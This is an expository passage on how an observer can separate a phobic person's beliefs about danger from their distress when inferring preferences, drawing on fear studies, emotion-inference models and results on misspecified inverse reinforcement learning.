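The spider-enclosure experiments measured what people expected the spider to do, but not how they expected the encounter to feel. In *Expectations of objective threats and aversive feelings in specific fears*, Elsey and Kindt (2021) asked about both in five online experiments with 560 people in the United States. Some questions were about harm, such as a spider biting or a needle breaking in the person's arm. Others were about feelings, such as being so scared that "it just feels absolutely terrible".

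The first experiment compared 60 people who feared needles with 73 who didn't. The fearful group thought both harm and bad feelings were more likely to happen to them. But the groups largely agreed when they could win money for accurately predicting what had happened to 50 phobic patients. Fearful participants lowered their estimates of harm, but expected the patients to feel even worse than they expected to feel themselves.

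In the other four experiments, people with a fear of spiders, needles or snakes imagined an encounter. Before giving their ratings, about half of them considered whether they would bet money on each event really happening. In the two spider experiments, considering the bet lowered expectations of harm but had little effect on expectations of feeling terrible. If you picked one person from each group at random, the person who hadn't considered a bet would give the higher rating for harm about 67% of the time. For feeling terrible, the figure was about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The needle experiment had a similar result, but the snake experiment was too small to be conclusive.

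Elsey and Kindt also asked which would be worse, the danger or how the encounter would make the person feel:

| Experiment | Fearful participants who said the feeling |
|---|---|
| 1: needles | 90% |
| 2: spiders | 95% |
| 3: spiders | 89% |
| 4: needles | 82% |
| 5: snakes | 75% |

Even this rough ranking could be enough for the observer to decide what to do about the storeroom. The harm term and the distress add up to 25, so if distress is the larger, it must be more than 12.5. That is above the break-even point of 10, so a visit would be worth less than −2.5 to the person. This assumes that the person was comparing the two parts of the deterrent, and that the fear would be as bad as they expect.

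But people may have chosen the feeling partly because the danger was small. The question specified that the spider or snake wasn't venomous, and 64% of the people who didn't fear needles also chose the feeling over the danger.

The choice of participants also limits these findings. Elsey and Kindt recruited people online who said they were more afraid than average, and did not diagnose them. The spider-fearful group's questionnaire scores were similar to those of phobic people in earlier research, but the needle and snake groups scored at the low end of the phobic range. Participants also only imagined the encounters. The thesis experiments with a real spider recruited young women without a clinical diagnosis.

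Some smaller clinical studies had similar results. Elsey and Kindt cite research by McNally and Steketee in which people with animal phobias mostly feared panic symptoms, and only a few feared danger from the animal. In another study by Lipsitz and colleagues, 25% of people with animal phobias reported concerns about harm or catastrophe, while 50% were mainly concerned about an emotion, particularly disgust. Disgust belongs in the distress term too, because someone can find a spider revolting without thinking it will do anything.

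### How likely and how bad

The harm term multiplies how likely the feared event is by how bad it would be, and a person might get either wrong. In *Cognitive Biases in Generalized Social Phobia* (1996), the psychologist Edna Foa and her colleagues studied these errors as separate biases. They asked people with social phobia to estimate how likely various unpleasant events were and how bad they would be. For social events, these people gave higher estimates of both than people without an anxiety disorder did.

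Overestimating how bad the feared event would be hardly affects the real value calculated for a visit to the storeroom. Once the observer has corrected the probability to 0.001, even an event worth −250 adds only 0.25 to the expected harm. The overestimate matters much more when the feared event is common. Suppose someone correctly believes they have a 50% chance of blushing at a party and thinks blushing would be worth −40, for an expected harm of 20. If blushing would really be worth only −4, the expected harm is 2. An observer who checked only the probability would miss this overestimate.

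When a person expects an embarrassment to be very bad, that can also reflect either a mistake or a preference. They may think they would feel humiliated for weeks, which experience could disprove. Or they may know that the moment would pass quickly and still care a great deal about how they come across, in which case there is no false belief to correct.

People may also misjudge how likely they are to encounter what they fear. Aue and Hoeppli (2012) gave participants information for estimating their chances of encountering spiders, snakes and birds. People who feared spiders overestimated their chance of encountering one, relative to the other animals, while the comparison group didn't.

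So even cue-driven distress can depend partly on a false belief. Suppose seeing a spider causes the person 15 units of distress and they are sure they will see one, but spiders are visible on only half of visits. Their average distress would be 7.5, and a visit would be worth $10 - 0.1 - 7.5 = +2.4$ instead of the −5.1 they expect. But if they spent the whole visit searching the corners for spiders, they might be just as frightened without seeing any.

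### Being wrong about one's own fear

People can also misjudge how frightened they will be. In his 1994 review *The Overprediction of Fear*, the psychologist Stanley Rachman found that fearful people tended to predict more fear than they reported when they faced the object or situation. When an encounter was less frightening than they had expected, they usually lowered their next prediction.

Preference inference therefore needs two distress terms. *Expected distress* is how bad the person thinks the fear will be, and it affects what they choose. *Experienced distress* is how bad the fear turns out to be, and it affects their welfare:

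$$V(\text{enter}) = 10 - \hat{p}H - D_{\text{expected}}$$

$$W(\text{enter}) = 10 - pH - D_{\text{experienced}}$$

Subtracting the first from the second shows how much the person underestimates the value of a visit:

$$W - V = (\hat{p} - p)H + (D_{\text{expected}} - D_{\text{experienced}})$$

A person who fears spiders can be mistaken about the danger and also about their own feelings. They can be wrong about their feelings even when they are completely right about spiders.

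If a person expects distress of 15 and the real expected harm is 0.1, a visit is good for them as long as their actual distress is below 9.9, about a third less than they expected. In the distress-only explanation, where they expect 24.9, it would have to be about 60% less. So a tendency to overpredict fear isn't enough to justify sending someone in. The observer would also need to know how large the overprediction was.

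The participants in Elsey and Kindt's experiments were fairly sure they would feel terrible, and imagining a bet did little to change that. But the experiments were online and didn't expose anyone to a spider, snake or needle, so the researchers couldn't check whether these predictions were right.

Avoidance would make such mistakes likely even if people's predictions were right on average. Suppose the person's expected distress varies randomly around the true level from day to day. They would stay out on the days when they expected the most fear, and on those days they would tend to be overestimating it. They would therefore miss the visits most likely to turn out better than they had feared.

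The research on overprediction may also not apply to people who refuse to face a spider in a laboratory, because they may cope less well than those who agree. Some of the drop between predicted and reported fear could be a statistical effect, because researchers who select people with unusually high predictions should expect their later reports to be closer to average.

### When fear changes the belief

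Fear can also lead people to believe they are in danger. In *If I Feel Anxious, There Must Be Danger* (1995), Arntz, Rauner and van den Hout gave short stories to people with spider phobia, other anxiety disorders or no disorder. The stories varied in whether the situation was objectively dangerous and whether the main character felt anxious. People with anxiety disorders rated a situation as more dangerous when the character felt anxious, while those without a disorder relied on the objective information.

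Reasoning like this could turn a small worry into a phobia. Suppose that distress is $150\,\hat{p}$, as in the belief-driven explanation, and that the person takes their own fear as evidence of danger:

$$\hat{p} = 0.01 + 0.006\,D$$

Without any fear, they would put the chance of harm at 0.01. But that belief causes some fear, the fear raises the belief, and so on until the believed chance reaches 0.10 and distress reaches 15. If they learned to give their fear half as much weight as evidence (0.003 instead of 0.006), the believed chance would settle at about 0.018 and distress at about 2.7. With the feared event worth −100, going in would then look worth +5.5, and they would go in about 75% of the time, even though they had learned nothing new about spiders.

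The link between fear and judgements of risk isn't specific to phobias. For example, Hengen and Alpers (2019) connect it with higher estimates of terrorism risk after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The link also makes it harder to interpret the thesis result that ratings of danger rose and fell with fear. The women's expectations of harm may have increased their fear or resulted from it.

Sometimes the fear creates a real danger. Elsey and Kindt's participants estimated the chance that a needle-phobic person would lose control and be stabbed in the wrong place. When predicting what had happened to patients, fearful participants lowered their estimates for the other kinds of harm, but not clearly for this one. In their clinical work, Elsey and Kindt have also met people with a fear of heights who worry that panic will make them fall. Someone who trembles badly on a ladder may be right to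 worry. In the storeroom, if a terrified person had a 0.02 chance of running into a shelf and suffering harm worth −100, the real expected harm would be 2, compared with 0.1 for a calm visitor. An observer who used the calm visitor's figure would underestimate the danger.

Fear can also push beliefs the other way. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people that tested whether anxiety makes people believe they are safer than they are. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam briefly saw a striped pattern and said whether it tilted left or right. On each trial, one of the two directions meant a one-in-three chance of a painful electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answers couldn't affect whether they were shocked, and they could win money for judging accurately.

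Participants identified 72.3% of the safe patterns correctly but 68.6% of the patterns that could lead to a shock. The other experiments used various visual tasks and the threat of losing money. Across the first four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. The bias was larger when the patterns were harder to read. In the fifth experiment, the bias appeared when money was described as a possible loss but not as a possible gain.

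Engelmann and colleagues explain this with a model in which people partly choose what to believe. Believing that they are safe makes the wait less unpleasant, but makes them more likely to answer wrongly and takes some self-deception:

$$\hat{p} = p_0 - \frac{\sigma q Z}{M + 2\lambda}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability that the person would assign, without wishful thinking, to having seen the threatening pattern. $q$ is the chance of a shock after that pattern, and $Z$ is how bad the shock would be. $\sigma$ is how much the person minds the anxiety of waiting, $M$ is the reward for accuracy, and $\lambda$ is how hard it is for them to deceive themselves. The model predicts more wishful thinking when the threat is worse and less when the reward for accuracy is larger.

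The evidence for the bias is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it. Larger monetary losses made people report more anxiety but didn't significantly increase wishful thinking. In the first three experiments, raising the reward for accuracy by as much as 200 times didn't reduce wishful thinking. A higher reward reduced it only in the fourth experiment, where people could spend more time on the task, and only among those who worked harder and became more accurate. These results are also a reason not to assume that a bet shows exactly what a frightened person believes.

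The result seems to conflict with phobias, in which people tend to exaggerate the danger. The participants may have played down the threat because they couldn't avoid the shock, which left them few other ways to feel better. The person outside the storeroom can feel better by walking away, but if a burst pipe forced them to go in, they might start telling themselves that the spiders were harmless. This is speculative. The participants weren't selected for phobias, and some showed the opposite bias.

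Either kind of influence would cause problems for methods that treat beliefs and rewards as separate unknowns. Evans and colleagues, for example, start by assuming that every combination of the two is equally likely. But if someone's dread affects their estimate of the danger, that estimate is also evidence about their dread.

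## Collecting data that can separate belief from distress

To divide the 25, an observer needs data that depend more on the belief than on the distress, or the other way round. They can ask questions, offer bets and payments, record bodily reactions or change the room. It makes sense to measure belief and fear first and give information last, because telling the person the facts about spiders may change the belief that the observer wants to measure.

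| Measure | What it fixes | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Believed chance of harm | Fear can push the number up |
| Bet | The chance the person stands by when money is at stake | A different belief may drive the avoidance |
| Rating before a visit | Expected distress | Embarrassment, exaggeration, no common unit |
| Rating during a visit | Experienced distress | The most frightened people won't go in |
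| Heart rate, sweating, facial muscles | Timing and strength of a reaction | Arousal isn't the same as suffering |
| Payment to go in | Total deterrent and sensitivity | Habit looks like a deterrent |
| Payment to feel calm | Expected distress, in the same units as the tools | The offer is hard to imagine |
| Glass barrier | Distress that remains when harm is impossible | The person may not trust the glass |
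| Credible information | Deterrent that remains once the belief is true | The person may not believe it |

### Asking and betting about danger

Asking someone is the easiest way to find out how dangerous they think the storeroom is. Suppose they say a visit carries a 0.10 chance of harm. If the observer assumes that the harm has a disutility of 100 for them, based on the comparison with a bramble scratch, the harm term is 10, which leaves 15 for distress.

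The question about the chance of a bite has to cover the whole visit. Aue and Hoeppli, in *Encounter expectancy bias in fear of spiders* (2012), distinguish expecting to meet a spider from expecting bad consequences if you do. Someone might expect to meet a spider on half of their visits and to be bitten in one meeting out of five, which makes the chance of a bite 0.10 per visit. An observer who asked only how likely a meeting is to end in a bite would get the answer 0.20, double the harm term to 20 and attribute only 5 to distress. The observer would then value a visit at +4.9 instead of −5.1.

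People also use probability scales differently, and someone who gives high numbers for everything will seem more worried than they are. To correct for this, an observer could also ask about events whose real frequency the observer knows, such as rain in June. This would be safer than asking about something harmless. Cavanagh and Davey (2000), in *UCS expectancy biases in spider phobics*, found that people with spider phobia expected more unpleasant consequences from spiders than other people did, and consistently underestimated the chance of such consequences from things unrelated to their fear. A harmless comparison could therefore make their answers about spiders look even more extreme.

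Paying people based on their answers gives them a reason to report what they really believe. But the payment rule in Elsey's thesis showed that asking someone to split a sum between two outcomes doesn't reliably reveal their belief. A better method is to offer the person a choice between two ways to win the same prize. They can have €50 if a spider bites them on their next visit, or €50 if they draw a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. The observer changes the number of red balls until the person doesn't mind which offer they get. If that happens at 10 red balls, they believe the chance of a bite is 0.10. How much they like taking risks doesn't affect the result, because both offers have the same prize.

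It does matter if €50 would mean less to them after a bite. Tsakas raised this problem about the woman with the paralysed husband. The observer can reduce it by using a bet on something the person has no other stake in, such as whether the spider will leave its corner while the room is empty.

Gangadien and colleagues found that bets and ratings can also conflict, so an observer should collect both and check whether the conclusion depends on which one they use.

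### Measuring the fear

Elsey and Kindt also had most of their fearful participants rate how afraid they would be, from 0 for no fear to 100 for the worst fear imaginable, because asking how likely someone is to feel terrible doesn't measure how bad the feeling would be. This rating measures expected distress. Repeating it during a visit would measure experienced distress, and the difference would show how far the person had overpredicted their fear. People who refuse to go in can't supply the later rating, but some of them might agree to stand at the open door.

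A single number also leaves out what the fear is about. Ong, Soh and colleagues (2019) make this point about computer models of emotion in *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing*. These models often represent anger as a score, even though people are angry *at* something. A fear rating of 80 in the storeroom could mean fear of a bite or fear of a panic attack, so the observer should ask which.

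Reports contain errors, and an observer who uses them needs a model of those errors, just as softmax choice is a model of errors in choosing. A simple version is:

$$\text{report} = \text{shift} + \text{scale} \times D + \text{noise}$$

The shift represents a tendency to report a little more or less fear in every situation. The scale would be below 1 for someone who plays down strong fear out of embarrassment, and the noise represents day-to-day variation. Suppose the shift is 0, the scale is 1, and the person reports a distress of 12 (already converted into storeroom units). If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, this report is about 15 times as likely when their distress is 15 as when it is 0, so an observer who began with even odds would end up 94% sure that the distress is 15. If the standard deviation is 15, the report is only 1.35 times as likely, and the observer would end up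 57% sure.

Asking on several days reveals how noisy the reports are. But it doesn't reveal a constant bias, such as always reporting half the fear one feels, because the bias affects every report in the same way. To detect such a bias, the observer has to compare the reports with something else.

Bodily measures could help because they can be timed precisely. Gentsch, Grandjean and Scherer (2015), in *Appraisals Generate Specific Configurations of Facial Muscle Movements in a Gambling Task*, recorded muscle activity in the brow, cheek and forehead while people gambled. The activity began to depend on whether the person had won, lost or broken even about 0.6 seconds after the result appeared. Similar recordings in the storeroom might show whether someone reacts as soon as they see a spider or only when it moves towards them.

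Measures of arousal such as heart rate don't show how much a person suffers, because a heart can also race from excitement or from carrying boxes. These measures are probably best for comparing the same person in the same room before and after a single change. If the person's arousal and reported fear both fall, the observer has more reason to trust the report.

### What the person would pay

The observer can measure fear in the same units as everything else by offering the person a reward for going into the storeroom and raising it until they go in half the time. Here this happens when the reward is worth 15, which confirms that a visit looks worth −15 to them.

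This also checks the sensitivity, which the observer has so far assumed. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.2, a visit would look worth −30, and a reward of 15 would bring the person in only 18% of the time. But payment can't rule out habit, because someone kept out only by a strong habit could respond to every offer exactly the same way.

The observer also has to know that the person handles rewards normally when no spider is involved. *The cost of fear* (2025) compared 109 people with spider phobia and 81 matched controls in a virtual decision game to test whether the phobia impairs decisions only when something frightening is present or more generally. The observer could run a similar check by offering the person rewards for dull chores.

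The payment a person would need to go in measures the whole deterrent, danger and distress together. To isolate the distress, the observer could ask what the person would give up to make the same visit, with the same chance of a bite, but feel calm throughout. They would give up nothing if danger is the whole explanation, up to 15 if the distress is belief-driven or cue-driven, and up to 24.9 if distress is the whole explanation.

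Asking what the person would give up for a tablet that removes fear and changes nothing else is the most direct measure of the distress term. It is also the hardest to carry out, because no such tablet exists. A more familiar question is what they would give up to avoid ten minutes of a film they find equally frightening. Both answers reflect expected distress, so the observer would still need the person to rate their fear while in the storeroom to know how bad it really is.

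### Putting the spiders behind glass

Changing the room can show what sets off the fear. Suppose the observer moves the spiders into a sealed glass tank in plain view, and the person trusts the glass, so they now believe the chance of harm is zero. If danger or belief-driven distress was keeping them out, a visit now looks worth the full 10 and they go in 88% of the time. If the distress is cue-driven, seeing the spiders still lowers the value of a visit by 15, to −5, and they go in 27% of the time. If that distress was the whole reason they stayed out, they go in about 5% of the time.

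The observer could also hide the spiders without making the room any safer. For someone with cue-driven distress, only the harm term of 10 would then count against entering, so they would enter 50% of the time. Someone with belief-driven distress would still enter 4.7% of the time. But a person who can't see a spider may think it more likely to reach them, and the thought of it may frighten them as much as the sight.

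Either change may affect more than the observer intended. The women in the Munich experiment, for instance, still seemed to expect a virtual spider to do something. The observer can address this by asking again, after each change, what the person thinks will happen.

### Telling the person the truth

Now suppose that an expert whom the person trusts inspects the storeroom and explains that only one visit in a thousand ends in harm. The person believes this, so the believed chance of harm falls to 0.001. (If distress is the whole explanation, it was 0.001 already.) The explanations now make different predictions:

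| Explanation | Goes in before the news | Goes in after the news | Distress before | Distress after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger only | 4.7% | 87.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Belief-driven distress | 4.7% | 87.5% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Cue-driven distress | 4.7% | 26.5% | 15 | 15 |
| Distress only | 4.7% | 4.7% | 24.9 | 24.9 |

With cue-driven distress, for example, a visit looks worth −5.1 after the news, which gives 26.5% under the softmax rule.

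A few choices can now tell the observer more than ten thousand could before. If the person goes in on three of the next ten occasions, an observer who started by giving each explanation 25% should now give cue-driven distress about 97%. (This assumes that the visits themselves don't change the fear.)

Choices still can't distinguish the danger-only explanation from belief-driven distress, but measuring distress before the person hears the news can. At that point, the danger-only explanation predicts no distress and the other predicts 15, a gap that a reasonably accurate report could detect. After the news, the gap is 0.15, too small for any rating to detect. An observer who reassures the person first and asks about fear later has to rely on the person's memory of it. If the reassurance lasts, the difference between the explanations no longer affects what a visit is worth, but it matters again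 if the old belief returns.

The main weakness of the test is that people may hear reassurance without believing it. Suppose the person lowers their estimate only from 0.10 to 0.06. If danger or belief-driven distress is keeping them out, a visit will look worth 10 − 250 × 0.06 = −5, and they will go in 27% of the time. Cue-driven distress predicts almost the same rate for someone who fully believes the expert. If they ignored the expert completely, they would still go in 4.7% of the time, as though distress were the whole explanation.

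The observer therefore has to measure the belief again after the news, preferably with the bag of red balls, since a person can nod without believing what they were told. If the person now bets as though the chance were 0.001 but still stays out, their fear may be cue-driven, or they may have an alief that facts don't change. The test doesn't distinguish these, but in both cases more facts are unlikely to help.

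A person who believes the expert might also suffer a distress of 15 only because the chance of harm isn't zero. They would go in 26.5% of the time, just like someone with cue-driven distress. The glass tank can separate these two people because it removes the remaining 0.001 chance of harm. The first person would then go in 88% of the time, and the person with cue-driven distress 27%.

### Emotional reactions as evidence

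Inverse planning can use emotional reactions as observations alongside choices. The crudest way is to treat each reaction as a reward. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) does something similar with the facial reactions of people watching a software agent. It assumes that their reactions depend on what has just happened to the agent and what they anticipate next, but not on changes in what they expect of it. In the storeroom, such a method might treat a grimace as a sign that the presence of spiders is itself bad for the person, even if the person was grimacing at an imagined bite.

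To avoid this mistake, the observer needs a model of what causes the emotion. In *Affective cognition*, Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015) had 100 people watch stick figures spin a wheel with three cash prizes and rate how each figure felt. The ratings depended on the amount won and on how it compared with the wheel's average payout. People thought a disappointing result would affect the figures more than an equally large pleasant surprise.

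Another 122 people saw a figure's emotions but not the prize, and judged how likely each prize was. Bayes' rule gives the answer by running the earlier pattern backwards:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{emotion}) \propto P(\text{emotion} \mid \text{prize})\,P(\text{prize})$$

These predictions correlated at 0.81 with people's judgements. Two halves of the judgements correlated with each other at only 0.90, so the model could not have done much better.

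The figures' expectations were printed on the wheel. An observer of a phobia has to infer the expectation too, and Wu, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, studied this harder problem. In their model, a person's belief $b$ and desire $g$ lead to an action $a$. While the person waits for the outcome, they have a reaction $r_0$, which is positive if they expect to get what they want. Once they know the outcome $o$, they have another reaction, $r_1$, which depends on whether they wanted it and whether they expected it. Running this backwards gives:

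$$P(b, g \mid a, o, r_0, r_1) \propto P(r_1 \mid b, g, a, o)\;P(r_0 \mid b, g, a)\;P(a \mid b, g)\;P(b, g)$$

The last two factors are ordinary inverse planning, and the other two add the reactions.

In the experiments, participants read about Grace, who learns that a plane has crashed on a route that her colleague John often flies. Grace may want John to live or to die, and may believe that he was on that plane or on a safe one. Participants learned what had happened to John, saw a photograph of Grace's reaction to the news, and rated each combination of belief and desire. The 52 people who saw only this reaction could usually tell what Grace wanted but not what she had believed, and they picked out the right combination in two of eight versions of the story. Another 57 people also saw Grace's face before she heard the news, and picked out the right combination in all eight. If Grace went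 from happy to unhappy, or the reverse, they inferred that her belief had been false.

Wu and colleagues had other participants rate how plausible each reaction was for each state of mind, and put these ratings into the equation. The equation's results correlated at 0.95 with the judgements in both experiments. Without the reactions, the correlations were below 0.15.

This suggests that an observer should record the person's expression before they enter the storeroom as well as after they come out. Relief on coming out unharmed could mean that they had expected a bite, or just that they were glad to get away from the spiders. A calm face before going in would make it much less likely that they had expected a bite.

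Grace's photographs were easy to read, and the model assumed that observers recognise her emotion perfectly. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, drop this assumption by treating the emotion $e$ as hidden and the expression $x$ as evidence of it:

$$P(b, g \mid x, o) \propto P(b, g) \sum_{e} P(x \mid e)\,P(e \mid b, g, o)$$

The factor $P(x \mid e)$ is an error model for faces, and it could also describe errors in ratings or heart rates. It matters because intense joy and intense distress can look alike, and because people from different cultures read faces differently. Knowing the situation helps. When the 2015 study showed people a face together with the prize, a model that combined both cues matched their judgements better than a model that used either cue alone. But *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited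 and variable* (2024) tests the same kind of model and reports that how well people combine the two cues depends on the emotion and the individual.

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) uses a model like this to infer what a contestant wanted and believed from their choice in a television game. It then predicts 20 emotions that the contestant will feel at the result. In the storeroom, each explanation could predict a reaction in the same way, and the observer could check which prediction comes true.

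Suppose the person looks frightened at the door before the expert's news, looks calm afterwards with the spiders still in view, and then goes in. The probabilities of each face below are invented and allow for misreading:

| Explanation | Frightened before | Calm after | Goes in after | Probability given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger only | 10% | 90% | 87.5% | 11% |
| Belief-driven distress | 80% | 80% | 87.5% | 82% |
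| Cue-driven distress | 80% | 20% | 26.5% | 6% |
| Distress only | 90% | 10% | 4.7% | 1% |

The observer started with a 25% probability on each explanation. The choice alone would have left "danger only" and "belief-driven distress" equally likely, but the frightened face before the news distinguished them.

In these models, beliefs affect emotions but emotions don't affect beliefs. In phobias, though, fear may also raise the believed chance of harm. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad, 2022) describes a model with biases that emotions can strengthen, fitted individually to 15 people. A simpler precaution is to ask the person about the danger both at the kitchen table and at the storeroom door, and use the answer from the door when interpreting their facial expression there.

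A more serious problem is that evidence from actions can outweigh evidence from faces. Wu and colleagues also told a story in which Grace puts a white powder into John's coffee. In some versions she wants him to live but believes the powder is poison, and puts it in anyway. People who saw Grace's reaction to the outcome could tell that she wanted John to live, but wrongly concluded that she thought the powder was sugar, because otherwise her action made no sense. Another group also saw her face beforehand, but identified the right state of mind in only one of the four versions where her action didn't fit it. The model tended to make the same mistakes, because it is based on the same assumption that people act on their desires and beliefs.

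Wu and colleagues warn that observers may invent beliefs to explain what someone does under coercion, addiction or compulsion. Phobias could easily produce the same error. If someone wants the drill, says the spiders are harmless and still stays out, an observer who considers only drills and bites will conclude that the person secretly expects a bite. Adding a distress term to the reward function lets the observer explain why the person stays out while still believing what they say.

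## Checking whether the split can be trusted

A model can attribute the whole 25 to either harm or distress and still fit the person's past choices. The mistake shows up later, when the person does something the model didn't predict or suffers from something it recommended.

### Which way each mistake points

Suppose the person has cue-driven distress, but the observer attributes the whole 25 to a false belief. The observer will predict that the person usually goes in after hearing the truth, and benefits from it. But the person will go in much less often than predicted, and each visit will leave them worse off. The observer therefore overestimates the value of visits, and might respond to the person still staying out by explaining the same facts again.

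An observer who attributes all of a person's avoidance to distress overestimates how bad visits are for them. If imagined danger is the whole explanation, the person would usually go in once they knew the truth, and would benefit from going. But the observer's model predicts that the truth won't help, so the observer has little reason to share it. The mistake can last for years because nobody tests this prediction by telling the person the truth.

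The observer may also be wrong about the spiders. Suppose one visit in ten really ends in a bite, as the person thinks, and the figure of 0.001 comes from an expert who searched the wrong place. With a bite worth −250, each visit leaves the person worse off by 15 on average. Any true chance above 0.04 would make a visit bad for them. If they trust the expert, they will now go in 87.5% of the time, as the model predicts.

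| What is true | What the observer concludes | Predicted visits after the news | Actual visits after the news | Estimated value of a visit | Real value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-driven distress | Danger only | 87.5% | 26.5% | +9.75 | −5.1 |
| Danger only | Distress only | 4.7% | 87.5% | −15 | +9.75 |
| Real danger, as the person believes | Danger only, and imaginary | 87.5% | 87.5% | +9.75 | −15 |

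The last row is the most worrying, because giving the person information can't reveal the error. The information may be false, and what they do afterwards depends on whether they believe it. The observer therefore has to check the danger separately. If one visit in ten ended in harm, a run of fifty harmless visits would have a probability of 0.5%. But this person would need about a thousand opportunities to make fifty visits, so it would be quicker to ask how other people have fared there.

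Avoidance can be evidence of danger, as in Herman and colleagues' forest example. Someone who has lived beside a storeroom for years may likewise know something that a visiting expert doesn't.

### How far a wrong model can mislead

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies the general question of when an observer can infer the right reward despite having a wrong model of how a person chooses. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so that any remaining error comes from the model.

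They judged the result by two standards. The stricter one requires the inferred reward to rank all possible plans in the same order as the true reward. The looser one requires only that the same plans rank best under both rewards.

On the looser standard, a softmax model of choice identifies the right plans for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact pattern of their errors. It meets the stricter standard only if it is wrong about nothing except the value of the sensitivity. A model that assumes people always choose the best action meets neither standard if that assumption is at all wrong.

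Neither result protects the observer from error at the storeroom. If the danger is imaginary and there is no distress, going in is the best action, but the person does so only 4.7% of the time rather than most of the time. The tolerance for a wrong sensitivity covers only the ranking of plans, so it doesn't help much either. The storeroom calculation also uses a benefit of 10 and a value of −100 for a bite, which the observer got from elsewhere. If the true sensitivity were 0.5, the deterrent would be 16. Subtracting a harm term of 10 would leave distress of 6, and a visit would be worth +3.9 instead of −5.1.

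The theorem that bears most directly on false beliefs concerns the dynamics. Let $\tau_1$ be the outcome probabilities that the observer thinks the person plans with, and $\tau_2$ the ones they really plan with. Suppose that under either set of probabilities $\tau$, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour whenever they give every action the same average reward:

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s')$$

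Softmax choice has this property. Skalse and Abate proved that if $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ differ at all, the inferred reward may have different best plans from the true reward, even with unlimited data.

To see why, suppose a calm visit to the storeroom is worth +10 and a visit with a bite −240. Someone who puts the chance of a bite at 0.10 will value going in at −15. Someone with the same belief who longs to be bitten might value a calm visit at −100 and a visit with a bite at +750. They will also value going in at −15, so they will behave identically. But at the true chance of 0.001, a visit is worth +9.75 under the first reward function and about −99 under the second.

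Nearly correct dynamics do not guarantee nearly correct rewards, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that they would lead to them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error with a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all plans in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost any two reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate proved that however close the dynamics $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. A slightly wrong discount rate has the same effect in any environment where actions make a difference.

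One of their examples is an agent on a grid. When it steers right on slippery ground, it is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. Two reward functions can both average 1 for steering right there, although one rewards a straight step to the right and the other penalises it and makes up the difference on the diagonals. Watching the agent on slippery ground therefore can't show which reward function it has. On firm ground, where it always moves straight, the agent would go right under the first and left under the second.

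These are worst-case results, so a single awkward pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. An observer who can rule out such pairs may do much better. Suppose the observer knows that a calm visit is worth +10 and that there is no distress. If the observer thinks the person puts the chance of a bite at 0.11, when the person actually puts it at 0.10, the observer will infer that a bite is worth −227 instead of −250, and the estimated value of a visit will be off by only 0.02.

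Skalse and Abate accept that restrictions like this could help, but only if the true reward satisfies them. The assumption of no distress may well be false for someone with a phobia. Skalse and Abate also suggest combining behaviour with other kinds of data.

### What more data can't repair

More data won't help an observer who interprets all of it with the same wrong belief. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) studied a version of this problem in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. In their setup, people compare pairs of recorded episodes, and a program infers the reward behind their preferences. The recordings don't show the true state of the world, so the program estimates how likely each state was at each moment, using a learned model of the world that is slightly wrong.

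They proved a limit on the error in the learned reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is:

$$\text{error} \lesssim \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\zeta}} + \sqrt{\zeta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\epsilon$ is the average error in the program's beliefs, and $\zeta$ is a setting that keeps the estimate stable. A hundred times as many comparisons would cut the first term to a tenth, but wouldn't directly reduce the other two. With the recommended $\zeta$, those two terms are proportional to the square root of $\epsilon$, so halving them requires cutting the belief error to a quarter.

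Zolnouri and Cayci also ran simulations with 10 to 50,000 comparisons, holding the belief error at one of five levels from 0.05 to 0.30. The learned reward became more accurate with more comparisons. For a given number of comparisons, it was generally less accurate when the belief error was larger.

The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so the actual error may be smaller. It also concerns the program's mistakes about the world, while the model assumes that people judge each episode by the correct probabilities.

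In the storeroom, though, more choices can't correct a wrong assumption about what the person believes. Suppose the observer thinks the person puts the chance of a bite at 0.15, when the person actually puts it at 0.10. With a bite worth −100, the observer will infer distress of 10 instead of 15, and will value a visit at −0.1 instead of −5.1. Observing another thousand choices would give a more precise estimate of the total of 25, but the inferred distress would still be off by 5.

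### When staying out becomes a goal

An observer can also mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

Marklund and colleagues show that confusing the two can be disastrous, even though the assistant would at least be helping Alice do what she already does. In their example, an agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through an unpleasant state to reach a goal, and then has to wait again.

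Suppose waiting is worth 0 and lasts 100 steps on average, the intermediate state is worth −1, and the goal is worth 100. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose a learned reward gives the intermediate state +5 because people kept choosing it on their way to the goal. Under the learned reward, a full round earns about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

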